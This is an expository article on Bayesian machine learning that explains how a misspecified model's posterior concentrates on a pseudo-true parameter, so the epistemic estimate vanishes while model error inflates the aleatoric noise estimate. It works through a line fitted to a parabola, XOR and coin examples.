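# How a Misspecified Bayesian Model Reports Its Own Error as Irreducible Noise

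## The posterior and the two parts of predictive uncertainty

Bayesian machine learning represents the uncertainty that remains about a model's parameters after seeing the data as a probability distribution, called the posterior. Predictions made from the posterior carry two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the process that produces the data. For example, the next toss of a fair coin stays unpredictable however many tosses one has recorded. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more information can remove it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with the Swahili word "kichwa". Someone who has no idea whether it means "head" or "tail" is as unsure as someone waiting for a coin to land, but can easily find out.

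Practitioners estimate each part and act on the estimates, for instance by collecting data where the epistemic estimate is high. When interpreting these estimates, they usually assume that some setting of the parameters reproduces the process that generated the data. If no setting does, the model makes a systematic error that more data of the same kind will not remove, and much of that error can be included in the aleatoric estimate as if it were irreducible noise.

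### From prior to forecast

A model, in this setting, is a family of probability distributions, one for each value of a parameter θ. The parameter may be a single number or the millions of weights in a neural network. For an input x, the model assigns outcome y the probability p(y | x, θ), or a probability density if y is continuous. Multiplying these probabilities over all the observed data D gives the likelihood p(D | θ), which measures how well each θ accounts for the data. The prior p(θ) spreads probability over parameter values before any data arrive. Bayes' rule combines the two:

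p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / ∫ p(D | θ′) p(θ′) dθ′

The result is the posterior, the distribution over parameters after the data have come in. The denominator only makes the total probability equal one. To forecast a new outcome, one averages the model's predictions over the posterior, which gives the posterior predictive:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Nobody can compute these integrals exactly for large models. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (Simeone and Romano, 2025) describes the common substitute, which is to draw a few parameter values from an approximate posterior and average the resulting forecasts. The models with these parameter values form an ensemble.

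### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is. For a distribution p over a finite set of outcomes it is

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

and with logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47, and a two-headed coin has none.

The quantity −log p(y) is also a penalty, the log-loss, for having given probability p(y) to the outcome that occurred. Suppose outcomes follow a true distribution g and a forecaster uses p. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, set out the standard identity for the average penalty:

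expected log-loss = H(g) + KL(g ‖ p), where KL(g ‖ p) = Σ g(y) log [g(y) / p(y)]

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra loss from predicting with p when g is true. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and g are identical. A forecaster who gives even odds on the nine-in-ten coin loses 1 bit per toss, of which 0.47 is entropy and 0.53 is KL divergence. The loss alone does not show this split, because a perfect forecaster of a fair coin also loses 1 bit per toss, all of it entropy.

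Squared error splits the same way. If the outcome at x has true mean μ(x) and true variance σ²(x), a predictor f has expected squared error σ²(x) + (f(x) − μ(x))², where the first term is unavoidable. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, call the second term the excess risk and argue that it is the right measure of epistemic uncertainty because it includes errors from a wrong model. Computing it requires knowing μ(x), or at least having a noise estimate from another source.

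### The two standard decompositions

The usual measures avoid the truth altogether and work from the posterior. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, give two of them. The first uses entropy:

H[p(y | x, D)] = E[H[p(y | x, θ)]] + I(y; θ | x, D)

The left side is the entropy of the posterior predictive, which measures the total uncertainty about y at input x. E denotes an average over θ weighted by the posterior, so E[H[p(y | x, θ)]] is the average entropy of the outcome under each parameter value. This average is the aleatoric estimate, on the reasoning that fixing θ removes all doubt about the parameters and leaves only the uncertainty that the model represents as chance.

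The last term, I(y; θ | x, D), is the mutual information between outcome and parameter, and it serves as the epistemic estimate. It is the average amount by which learning θ would lower the entropy of y. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, write it as the average KL divergence from the pooled forecast to the forecast of a single θ. This form makes it easier to see that the term is zero if all parameter values with posterior weight make the same forecast.

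Mutual information was first used in machine learning to choose data. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby and colleagues (2011) used it to pick the input on which predictions from different parameters under the posterior disagree most, and called the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD). The entropy split is still the standard one, and the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists active learning, selective prediction (declining to answer when unsure) and detecting unfamiliar inputs among its uses.

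For numerical outcomes the variance often serves better:

Var(y | x, D) = E[Var(y | x, θ)] + Var(E[y | x, θ])

Here Var(y | x, D) is the variance of the posterior predictive. Each θ implies a mean and a variance for y. The aleatoric estimate is the average of those variances over the posterior, and the epistemic estimate is the variance of those means over the posterior.

The entropy split worked as intended when Depeweg and colleagues tested it on data from a sine curve whose noise level changed with x. They sampled 750 inputs in three clusters. The epistemic estimate was high in the gaps between clusters and low where data were dense. Total uncertainty did not identify the gaps, because it was similar in noisy regions and regions with few data.

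The position paper *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2026) calls the two terms the "aleatoric estimate" and the "epistemic estimate". The word "estimate" is worth keeping because both equations use only quantities from the model and its posterior, and neither includes the true distribution g.

### A coin of unknown bias

A coin toss illustrates the split when the model is correct. Let θ be the unknown probability of heads, and let the tosses be independent. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare two states of knowledge: a uniform distribution over θ, which treats all biases as equally likely, and certainty that θ = 1/2. Both give a posterior predictive probability of one half for heads, so the forecast is the same whether we are ignorant about the coin or know that it is fair, but the decomposition differs. Certainty that the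 coin is fair gives an aleatoric estimate of 1 bit and an epistemic estimate of zero. For the uniform distribution, Wimmer and colleagues give an aleatoric estimate of 0.72 bits and an epistemic estimate of 0.28 bits.

Starting from that uniform prior, Bayes' rule gives the following values if half of the tosses come up heads.

| Tosses | Aleatoric estimate (bits) | Epistemic estimate (bits) | Expected variance | Variance of the mean |
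|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.231 | 0.019 |
| 100 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.248 | 0.002 |

The total stays at 1 bit, or a variance of 0.25, throughout. The epistemic estimate falls toward zero, while the aleatoric estimate rises to the entropy of a fair coin, which is the correct answer. For a two-headed coin, the aleatoric estimate also starts at 0.72 bits, since no toss has yet distinguished it from any other coin. After 100 heads in a row, the estimate has fallen to 0.07 bits, and it continues toward the correct value of zero.

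There is reason to doubt the starting values. Wimmer and colleagues object that a learner with no data should attribute its uncertainty to ignorance, whereas the formula attributes most of it to chance. Bickford Smith and colleagues measured a related error by comparing the mutual information with the actual fall in predictive entropy that unlimited data would bring. They used a fair coin and samples of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tosses, averaging over 50 repetitions. The two quantities could differ widely after few tosses, but the gap shrank as the sample grew. For a coin, then, more tosses are enough to correct the error. This depends on the model containing the true coin, which it does for any bias, provided the tosses are independent and the bias stays fixed.

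### Well-specified and misspecified models

*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) calls a model correctly specified, or well-specified, if some parameter value reproduces the distribution that generated the data. If none does, the model is misspecified. When predicting y from x, misspecification means that no single θ makes p(y | x, θ) equal to the true g(y | x) at every input that occurs.

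In a slightly different test, Lahlou and colleagues check whether the best possible predictor for a given loss lies within the model class. The two tests can give different results. For example, a regression with the correct mean but the wrong noise shape fails Jewson's test but passes theirs under squared error, where only the mean matters. The two examples below fail both tests.

Model error is the systematic gap between the true conditional distribution and the best one the model can express. It differs from estimation bias, which arises from finite data, priors or regularization (methods that keep a fit from following its data too closely) and can occur even when the model class contains the truth. Model error does not shrink as the sample grows. Jewson contrasts it with a poorly chosen prior, whose influence fades as data accumulate, while more data generally do not correct a misspecified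 likelihood.

Model error is epistemic in the ordinary sense, since it reflects a lack of knowledge about the right model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman classify it this way, as does the taxonomy *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), which counts it as a systematic epistemic uncertainty that persists until someone corrects the modelling assumptions. But mutual information measures only disagreement among the parameter values that the model already has. Simeone and Romano therefore consider mutual information a meaningful measure of epistemic uncertainty only if the prior and likelihood are well-specified.

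### The argument in four premises

The case that a misspecified model passes off its error as noise runs as follows.

1. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the pseudo-true parameter, the value of θ whose distribution is closest to the true one in KL divergence, even if the closest is not close.
2. Once the posterior has concentrated, all parameter values that retain weight make the same forecast, so the mutual information, and likewise the variance of the predicted mean, falls to zero.
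3. The model error remains, and the fit absorbs it into the aleatoric estimate, which comes out above the true noise.
4. Users of the decomposition read the aleatoric estimate as noise that no further data can remove.

Someone with a large data set and a wrong model will then see no epistemic uncertainty and a lot of noise, and may conclude there is nothing left to learn. The first three premises are mathematical claims that each hold only under certain conditions, and the fourth is a claim about practice.

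Premise 1 rests on long-established theory. McLatchie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* that, as a consequence, the posterior narrows around the best-fitting parameter even when the model describes the data poorly. A narrow posterior therefore shows that one parameter value fits better than the others within the model, not that the model fits well.

For premise 2, it is enough that the posterior concentrates on a single forecast. Many different weight settings of a large neural network can compute the same function, so the posterior over weights may stay wide indefinitely. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) shows that the variance of the predicted mean still vanishes at every fixed input if the posterior concentrates on one function.

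Premise 3 is easiest to observe when the labels contain no noise. In *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati (2026) trained ensembles of ten neural networks to predict molecular energies given by quantum-chemical calculations, which always return the same energy for the same arrangement of atoms. Each network also produced a variance, which by convention measures noise. Because the labels have no randomness, Tolloso et al. interpret this variance as variation the model fails to explain, "whether due to limited data, misspecification or optimization". *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that imitate deterministic engineering simulations, likewise treats its fitted residual variance as model discrepancy rather than physical randomness.

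The molecular study also complicates premise 3. On arrangements unlike the training data, the learned variance ended one to two orders of magnitude below the squared error. Tolloso and colleagues suggest that the variance had shrunk along with the errors on the training data. A noise estimate of this kind can include only the error that remains on the training data after fitting, so the premise is better supported for a rigid model, which cannot fit that data closely, than for a flexible one.

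*Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) explicitly adopts the reading in premise 4, describing the expected-entropy term as noise intrinsic to the data-generating process, which collecting more data cannot reduce. The word "irreducible" is disputed, because a new measurement or a better model may reduce uncertainty that more data of the same kind does not.

### A line through a parabola, and XOR without an interaction

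Two small problems make the premises concrete. In the first, the input x is uniform on the interval from −1 to 1, and the outcome is

y = x² + ε

where ε is Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance 0.01, a standard deviation of 0.1. The model is a straight line with unknown noise variance: given x, it takes y to be Gaussian with mean a + bx and variance s². Its parameters are a, b and s², and the prior gives positive density to every real a and b and every positive s². No choice of a and b turns a line into a parabola, so the model is misspecified. The true noise variance is 0.01 at every x. The quantities to watch are the value on which s² settles and the posterior variance of a + bx. Adding one term, cx², would make the model well-specified.

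The second problem is classification. There are two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and the four combinations are equally frequent. The label follows the exclusive-or rule, XOR: it is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. The labels contain no noise, so the true entropy of the label given the inputs is zero everywhere. The model is a logistic regression,

p(y = 1 | x₁, x₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)))

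without an interaction term, that is, without a term in the product x₁x₂. The expression a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ is the log-odds of label 1, positive when the model favours 1 and negative when it favours 0.

This model cannot represent XOR. The log-odds at (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to 2a + b₁ + b₂, and so do the log-odds at (0, 1) and (1, 0). XOR requires the first sum to be negative and the second to be positive, so no parameters can fit it, however many examples the model is trained on. With the interaction term, large enough weights would bring the forecasts arbitrarily close to the labels.

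## Where a misspecified posterior settles as data accumulate

According to premise 1, the posterior concentrates on the closest parameter value that the model contains, however far that value is from the truth. For a model that predicts y from x, closeness is the KL divergence at each input, averaged over inputs in the proportions in which they occur:

K(θ) = E_x[KL(g(y | x) ‖ p(y | x, θ))]

The pseudo-true parameter, θ*, minimizes K(θ). It also minimizes expected log-loss, because the two differ only by an entropy that does not depend on θ. K(θ*) is zero when the model is well specified, in which case θ* is the true parameter, and positive when the model is misspecified.

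For the line fitted to the parabola, minimizing the Gaussian log-loss over a and b is the same as least squares. When the inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, the best line is flat, with b = 0 and a = 1/3, the average of x². For XOR, neither input alone gives any information about the label, so the best logistic regression without an interaction term sets a, b₁ and b₂ to zero and predicts a probability of one half for every input.

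The pseudo-true value also depends on how the inputs are distributed, whereas a true parameter does not. If x were uniform from 0 to 1, the best line would have slope 1 and intercept −1/6, even though the rule linking y to x would be the same.

### Bayes' rule as a minimization

A rearrangement of Bayes' rule shows why the posterior heads for θ*. Let Q be any distribution over parameters, and let Lₙ(θ) be the average log-loss of θ on the n observations, −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ). Writing out the KL divergence from Q to the posterior gives

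KL(Q ‖ posterior) = n E_Q[Lₙ(θ)] + KL(Q ‖ prior) + log p(D)

where E_Q is an average over θ weighted by Q, and p(D) is the denominator in Bayes' rule. The left side is zero when Q is the posterior and positive otherwise, and log p(D) is the same for every Q. Dividing by n, the posterior is therefore the Q that minimizes

E_Q[Lₙ(θ)] + KL(Q ‖ prior) / n

*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* uses this variational form to explain concentration. The first term is the average log-loss of parameters drawn from Q. The second penalizes moving away from the prior and shrinks as 1/n, so with unlimited data only the first term matters. That term tends to a constant plus E_Q[K(θ)]. An average of K(θ) cannot be lower than its minimum, K(θ*), so the best Q puts all its weight on θ*. This holds whether K(θ*) is zero or large, because adding a constant to the loss of every θ does not change which Q is best.

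The same expression also gives the rate at which the posterior narrows. If there is a single parameter and Q has standard deviation δ around θ*, the spread raises the expected loss by about Vδ²/2, where V is the curvature (the second derivative) of K at θ*. Narrowing Q raises the prior penalty by about log(1/δ)/n. The sum is smallest when δ² = 1/(nV), so a hundred times as much data makes the posterior ten times narrower, even if the best fit is poor.

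### Theorems and their conditions

This derivation is only a sketch, because the minimizer for finite n need not approach the minimizer of the limiting expression. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, found conditions under which the posterior eventually keeps nearly all its mass near a set he called the "asymptotic carrier". This set depends on the model, the support of the prior and the true distribution. It can contain more than one point, and he showed by example that the posterior may then never converge. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions for convergence to a single point, again without assuming that the model is right. Exponential models, which include the Gaussian and the coin toss, meet these conditions under mild assumptions.

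Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved that the posterior also concentrates around the closest distribution in models that need infinitely many parameters. Their result assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and it has two main conditions. The prior must give positive probability to every KL neighbourhood of the closest distribution. The model's richness must also be limited, so that a bounded number of convex sets covers the distributions at any given distance from the closest one and the data can rule out each set.

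*On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which the condition on the prior is not sufficient, so the second condition matters. In some misspecified regressions, which come up again with SafeBayes, the posterior concentrates late or not at all.

A posterior that concentrates on a pseudo-true value can be harmless. Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem covers regression with a flexible prior on the mean function and assumed Gaussian noise. If the actual noise is not Gaussian, the model is misspecified, but the posterior still converges to the correct mean function, as least squares does. Fitting a line to a parabola is worse because the correct mean lies outside the model.

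### How wide the posterior is

For smooth models with finitely many parameters, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, established the shape of the posterior as well as its location. In large samples it approaches a normal distribution:

posterior ≈ Normal(θ̂, V⁻¹/n)

Here θ̂ is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the parameter value that gives the observed data the highest probability, and V is the matrix of second derivatives of K at θ*. The theorem requires θ* to be the unique minimizer and V to be positive definite, so that K rises in every direction away from θ*. The prior density must be continuous and positive near θ*, and the log-likelihood must be smooth there. There must also be tests on the data that separate θ* from distant values, which exist if the set of parameters is closed and bounded and the model varies continuously with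 θ.

The estimate θ̂ also varies from one sample to the next, and its covariance is different:

covariance of θ̂ ≈ V⁻¹ J V⁻¹ / n

J is the average over observations of the outer product of the gradient of log p(y | x, θ) at θ* with itself. V describes how sharply the expected loss rises away from θ*, and J describes how strongly individual observations pull on the estimate. Together they give the sandwich covariance, V⁻¹JV⁻¹, which determines the sampling error of θ̂. In a well-specified model V and J are equal, so the sandwich reduces to V⁻¹ and the width of the posterior matches that sampling error. Under misspecification they generally differ, and the posterior has the right centre but a width that doesn't match the sampling error.

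Kleijn and van der Vaart illustrate this with a Gaussian model with unknown mean θ and variance fixed at 1, fitted to data with mean zero and variance σ². Then θ* = 0, V = 1 and J = σ². If σ² = 2, a 95% credible interval contains θ* in only about 83% of samples. If σ² is below 1, the interval is too wide.

The slope of the line fitted to the parabola behaves similarly. Its posterior standard deviation is about 0.54/√n, but the estimated slope varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 0.67/√n. The sampling variation is larger because the line is furthest from the parabola at the two ends of the interval, where observations have the most influence on the slope. A 95% posterior interval for b therefore contains the pseudo-true slope, zero, about 89% of the time.

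Replacing V⁻¹ with the sandwich covariance corrects these intervals, but only as intervals for θ*. Both covariances shrink as 1/n and neither includes a term for the distance between the line and the parabola, so with enough data either one gives near certainty about a flat line.

The blog post *Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises* (2009) works through a case with σ² = 2, in which the data are an even mixture of two Gaussians centred at −1 and +1. The model again assumes a variance of 1. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates at θ = 0 and the forecast variance converges to 1, while the sample variance converges to 2. Comparing the two variances would immediately reveal the problem, but Bayes' rule does not include that comparison.

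*Pathwise Concentration Bounds for Bayesian Beliefs* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021) shows how quickly the rest of the model loses probability when the set of outcomes is finite. It divides the prior's support into distributions whose divergence from the observed frequencies is within ε of the minimum, and all others. After t observations, the posterior odds in favour of the first group are at least a constant times exp(αεt), for any α below 1. The bound requires the prior to give at least some minimum probability to every ball of a given radius around a distribution in its support. Any prior on finitely many distributions meets this condition.

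The bound applies to every possible sequence of data. For independent draws from a fixed distribution, Fudenberg and colleagues use it to give Berk's theorem an exponential rate. They show that the posterior mass outside any fixed ball around the KL minimizers shrinks exponentially, except with a probability that also shrinks exponentially. The 1/√n rate above is consistent with this, because a normal distribution whose width falls as 1/√n has exponentially little mass beyond any fixed distance from its center.

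### Two wrong coins

The theorems that give a single limit assume a single closest value. A coin shows what happens without one. Suppose a model allows only two biases, a probability of heads of 0.2 or of 0.8, and gives them equal prior probability, while the coin is in fact fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by 0.8/0.2 = 4, which adds 2 bits to the log-odds, and each tail subtracts 2 bits. Therefore

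log-odds of 0.8 against 0.2 = 2 (heads − tails) bits

Both biases have a divergence of 0.32 bits per toss from the fair coin, so on average the data favour neither. But the difference between the numbers of heads and tails is a random walk with a standard deviation of √n after n tosses, or 100 after 10,000 tosses. If there are 5,050 heads and 4,950 tails, which is typical for a fair coin, the log odds in favour of the bias of 0.8 are 200 bits. The model then gives odds of about 10⁶⁰ to 1 for a wrong value. The chance that both biases still have a posterior probability of at least 1% after 10,000 tosses is about 2.4%.

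Before the first toss, the model's forecast was perfect, because the average of 0.2 and 0.8 is one half. The data then make the forecast worse, by up to 0.32 bits per toss. The posterior's confidence in one value is not permanent. *Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises* describes the same behaviour for two Gaussians, where the random walk in the log odds keeps returning to zero, so the posterior repeatedly switches between the two values but spends more and more of its time far from an even split.

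*Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox* (Autzen, 2018) proves a version for ranges of coin biases. One hypothesis contains every bias above 1/2 + c and the other every bias below 1/2 − c, for some positive c. After many fair tosses, the posterior probability of the first hypothesis is close to 0 or close to 1, each with probability one half. Autzen argues that this probability ought to stay near one half, since neither hypothesis is closer to the truth.

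If c = 0, so that the allowed biases come arbitrarily close to one half, the posterior over the bias correctly concentrates on one half. The posterior probability that the coin is biased towards heads still does not settle, and in large samples it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

These examples depend on random fluctuation, but Fudenberg and colleagues consider a sequence that strictly alternates between heads and tails. Their model allows the probability of heads to be only 1/4 or 3/4. After every odd number of tosses there is one more head than tails, so 3/4 fits the data better, yet the odds in its favour stay at 3 to 1 however long the sequence gets. Their theorem therefore concerns distributions within ε of the best fit, not just the best fit itself.

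There is no tie when one value is closer to the truth, a situation Autzen calls much more benign, but the posterior may still need a lot of data to settle on that value. If the allowed biases are 0.2 and 0.79, the second is slightly closer to one half, and fair tosses favour it by 0.026 bits each on average. After 1,000 tosses its expected advantage is 26 bits, but chance moves the log-odds by about 62 bits in either direction, so the posterior favours the worse value about a third of the time. After 10,000 tosses it still does so about 9% of the time. The posterior eventually settles on the better value because the advantage grows as n and the fluctuation only as √n.

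Kleijn and van der Vaart regard exact ties as somewhat artificial, and their own example is a Gaussian model that excludes means between −1 and 1 when the true mean is 0. Symmetric problems can produce ties more naturally. If the XOR classifier has only one hidden unit, its log-odds can only rise or only fall along a single weighted sum of the inputs. At best, it classifies one of the four input combinations with near certainty and gives the other three a probability of 2/3 for the label that two of them share. This lowers the average loss from 1 bit to about 0.69 bits. The loss is the same whichever combination is classified with near certainty, so chance differences in how often each appears in the sample decide which solution the posterior favours.

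Premise 1 is false as stated when there is a tie, because the posterior has no limit. A weaker form of the argument still holds. At nearly any large sample size, almost all of the posterior's weight is on one of the tied values, so someone who looks at the posterior then will see little uncertainty.

### Many weights, one function

Different weight settings of a neural network can fit the data equally well because they compute the same function. In a network with one hidden layer, swapping two hidden units along with their incoming and outgoing weights does not change the output, so ten units have 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. For a network with exactly as many hidden units as the target function needs, *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* derives a limiting posterior that puts equal probability on each of these reordered copies.

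With more units than necessary, several units can also split the contribution of a single unit, and any fractions that add up to 1 give the same function. The limiting posterior then covers a continuous range of weights that more data will not narrow. A user who measured epistemic uncertainty by the variance of the weights, instead of the variance of the predicted mean, would wrongly conclude that much remained to learn.

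That analysis assumes the network can represent the target function. The 2012 theorem of Kleijn and van der Vaart does not apply to the weights of a misspecified network, because K is flat along directions that leave the function unchanged, so V is not positive definite. Their 2006 theorem concerns distributions instead of parameters, so it treats all weight settings with the same forecasts as a single point. If its conditions hold and one function is closest to the truth, the posterior settles on that function, which is enough for premise 2. If different functions fit equally well, they behave like the two coins.

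### Whether to believe in the pseudo-true value

Under Bayes' rule the posterior settles on θ*, but a person who suspects the model is wrong may have no reason to believe in that value. Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, ask which prior beliefs would justify certainty about this pseudo-true value. They consider economic quantities that have a meaning outside the model, such as the average effect of a treatment. To set sampling error aside, they assume the researcher knows the distribution of the data exactly.

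In their setting, the model implies a set of linear equations for θ, with more equations than unknowns. If the model is wrong, the true θ satisfies these equations only up to some errors η. The pseudo-true value is the θ that minimizes a weighted sum of squared errors, and the minimum is the observed misfit. A Bayesian who admits that the model may be wrong needs a prior for η as well as for θ.

Andrews and colleagues first take a normal prior for η and let its scale shrink towards zero. The posterior then concentrates on the pseudo-true value, even if the misfit shows that the model is badly wrong. Someone with this prior believes the errors must be as small as the data allow, and only the pseudo-true value makes them that small.

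The result fails if the misfit is positive and the Bayesian gives any weight to a fixed second prior under which errors of any size are possible. The posterior then no longer concentrates, and in the limit it is the same as if the second prior had been the only one, because errors of the observed size are overwhelmingly more likely under the second prior than under the first. Heavy-tailed priors, such as Student's t distribution, also prevent concentration, even as their scale shrinks to zero.

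An ordinary posterior has no η, which amounts to certainty that the errors are zero. Its confidence in θ* follows from that assumption, and a large misfit does not reduce that confidence.

Andrews and colleagues also construct intervals centred on the pseudo-true value, with width proportional to the square root of the misfit. Averaged over the prior, they contain the true θ at the stated rate for every prior in which the probability of η depends only on the overall size of the errors, under some further regularity conditions. A common alternative is to assume a maximum size for the errors and keep every θ compatible with it. Unlike these intervals, the resulting set shrinks as the misfit grows, and becomes a single point when the misfit reaches the assumed maximum.

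These results do not carry over directly to a neural network, because its weights usually have no meaning outside the model. There is then no true θ, and the forecast matters instead. This makes the pseudo-true value easier to defend, since no other single parameter value has a lower expected log-loss. But a forecaster can also average over several values. In the coin example, an even average of two wrong biases gives the true probability of heads, yet the posterior moves away from that average as data accumulate.

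Scientists do not usually become more confident in this way when a model keeps failing. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* gives the example of the Hubble tension, in which the standard cosmological model predicts a different expansion rate for the universe from the one astronomers measure. More measurements of the same kind would narrow the posterior over the model's parameters but would not make cosmologists surer that one of those parameter values is right.

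## How mutual information vanishes and the error enters the noise estimate

Once the posterior has concentrated on one forecast, the epistemic estimate is close to zero whether or not that forecast is right. If the model can adjust its noise level, the model error enters the aleatoric estimate, and the amount can be calculated exactly for the parabola and XOR. If the noise level is fixed, the error appears in neither estimate, and in some restricted models the aleatoric estimate falls below the true noise.

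### Why the epistemic estimate goes to zero

Let p_θ be the forecast that a single parameter value gives at input x, and let p̄ be the posterior predictive. The mutual information is

I(y; θ | x, D) = E[KL(p_θ ‖ p̄)]

*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) calls this quantity "predictive disagreement". It is zero if all parameter values with posterior weight give the same forecast.

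With finite data the forecasts are only nearly equal. For any fixed forecast r, the definition of KL divergence gives

E[KL(p_θ ‖ r)] = I(y; θ | x, D) + KL(p̄ ‖ r)

The last term cannot be negative, so the mutual information is at most the average divergence from r. If we take r to be the forecast at the pseudo-true parameter θ*, then the mutual information vanishes whenever the average divergence from that forecast vanishes.

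In classification, a little posterior weight on parameters that predict differently adds hardly any mutual information. With two possible labels and 0.1% of the weight on such parameters, the mutual information is at most about 0.012 bits. Numerical outcomes need one more condition, because predictions can be arbitrarily far apart. If a share 1/n of the posterior predicted a mean √n away from the rest, the variance of the predicted mean would stay near 1 as n grew. The posterior for a straight line has tails too thin for this to happen.

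For binary labels, Alamri and colleagues also bound the mutual information by the variance of the predicted probability. The lower bound is twice that variance, in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). If all predicted probabilities lie between ε and 1 − ε, the upper bound is the variance divided by 2ε(1 − ε). For example, if the probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.01 and stay between 0.1 and 0.9, the mutual information is between 0.0002 and 0.0006 nats. So when the probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, the two standard estimates of epistemic uncertainty, mutual information and variance, vanish together.

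### The epistemic estimate for the two examples

For the line fitted to the parabola, suppose first that the noise variance s² is known. With a prior spread widely enough to ignore, the formula that Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, give for the posterior covariance of the coefficients becomes s²(XᵀX)⁻¹, where X is the matrix with a row (1, xᵢ) for each observation. When x is uniform from −1 to 1, its mean is 0 and its mean square is 1/3. In large samples the intercept a therefore has posterior variance s²/n, the slope b has posterior variance 3s²/n, and the two are uncorrelated. The predicted mean at x has variance

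Var(a + bx) = s²(1 + 3x²)/n

A Gaussian with variance v has entropy ½ ln(2πe v). The posterior predictive has variance s² + s²(1 + 3x²)/n, and each single line has variance s². Subtracting the two entropies gives

I(y; θ | x, D) ≈ ½ ln(1 + (1 + 3x²)/n)

At x = 0 this is about 0.005 nats for n = 100 and 0.00005 nats for n = 10,000. At the ends of the interval it is roughly four times as large. Also learning s² from the data adds about 1/(2n), for a total of 0.010 nats at x = 0 and n = 100.

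The noise variance has cancelled, and the formula contains no outcomes. It would give the same values if the data did come from a straight line. In the variance decomposition, s² does not cancel, so a poor fit increases the epistemic estimate, but the estimate still shrinks as 1/n.

The error does not shrink as data accumulate. At x = 0 the best line predicts 1/3, while the true mean is 0. After 100 observations the posterior standard deviation of the prediction is about 0.031, so the true mean is about 11 standard deviations from the prediction. After 10,000 observations it is about 106 standard deviations away. Lahlou and colleagues conclude that a learner relying on posterior variance alone can be confidently wrong, and they trace the concern to Box and Draper's 1959 work on experimental design.

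For XOR, the log-loss is strictly convex in the weights, so the best fit is unique, with all weights at zero. Near this fit, the posterior variance of the log-odds is about 12/n at each of the four input combinations, which gives the predicted probability a variance of 0.75/n. The mutual information is therefore about 1.5/n nats. It falls from 0.022 bits after 100 examples to 0.0002 bits after 10,000, while the model still gets half of its labels wrong.

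### The fitted noise variance

The error in the parabola example goes into s². For a line with mean squared error R(a, b), the expected log-loss is

½ ln(2πs²) + R(a, b)/(2s²)

For any s², the best a and b minimize R. Setting the derivative with respect to s² to zero then gives s² = R. Grünwald and van Ommen call a model with this property reliable because it "correctly predicts how well it predicts". They stress that the property holds whether or not the fitted line is the true regression function.

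With a = 1/3 and b = 0, the mean squared model error is the variance of x², which is 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45, or about 0.089. The true noise adds 0.01, so

s² = 4/45 + 0.01 ≈ 0.099

About 90% of the fitted noise variance is model error. As the sample grows, the aleatoric estimate approaches 0.099 at every input, almost ten times the true noise variance. The epistemic estimate approaches zero, so the total also approaches 0.099.

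This total is the correct mean squared error when averaged over all inputs, but it is wrong at most individual inputs.

| Input | True noise variance | Squared model error | Total squared error | Fitted variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0.01 | 0.111 | 0.121 | 0.099 |
| x = ±0.58 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.099 |
| x = ±1 | 0.01 | 0.444 | 0.454 | 0.099 |
| Average | 0.01 | 0.089 | 0.099 | 0.099 |

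The line crosses the parabola near x = ±0.58, where it predicts the mean correctly and the only error is noise. The fitted variance is too large where |x| is between about 0.19 and 0.79, which covers 61% of the inputs, and too small elsewhere. The 95% prediction interval runs from −0.28 to 0.95 at every x. It contains about 96% of all outcomes, so checking only the overall rate would not reveal a problem, but it contains only 31% of outcomes at x = ±1.

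A reliable model can still misestimate the noise locally, even when its regression function is correct. In one of Grünwald and van Ommen's examples, half of the observations have noise variance σ₀² and the other half lie exactly on the true line. The best-fitting single variance is σ₀²/2, which is correct on average but half the true variance of the noisy observations and too large for the others. The average aleatoric estimate is also correct, because the mean has no model error to add to it.

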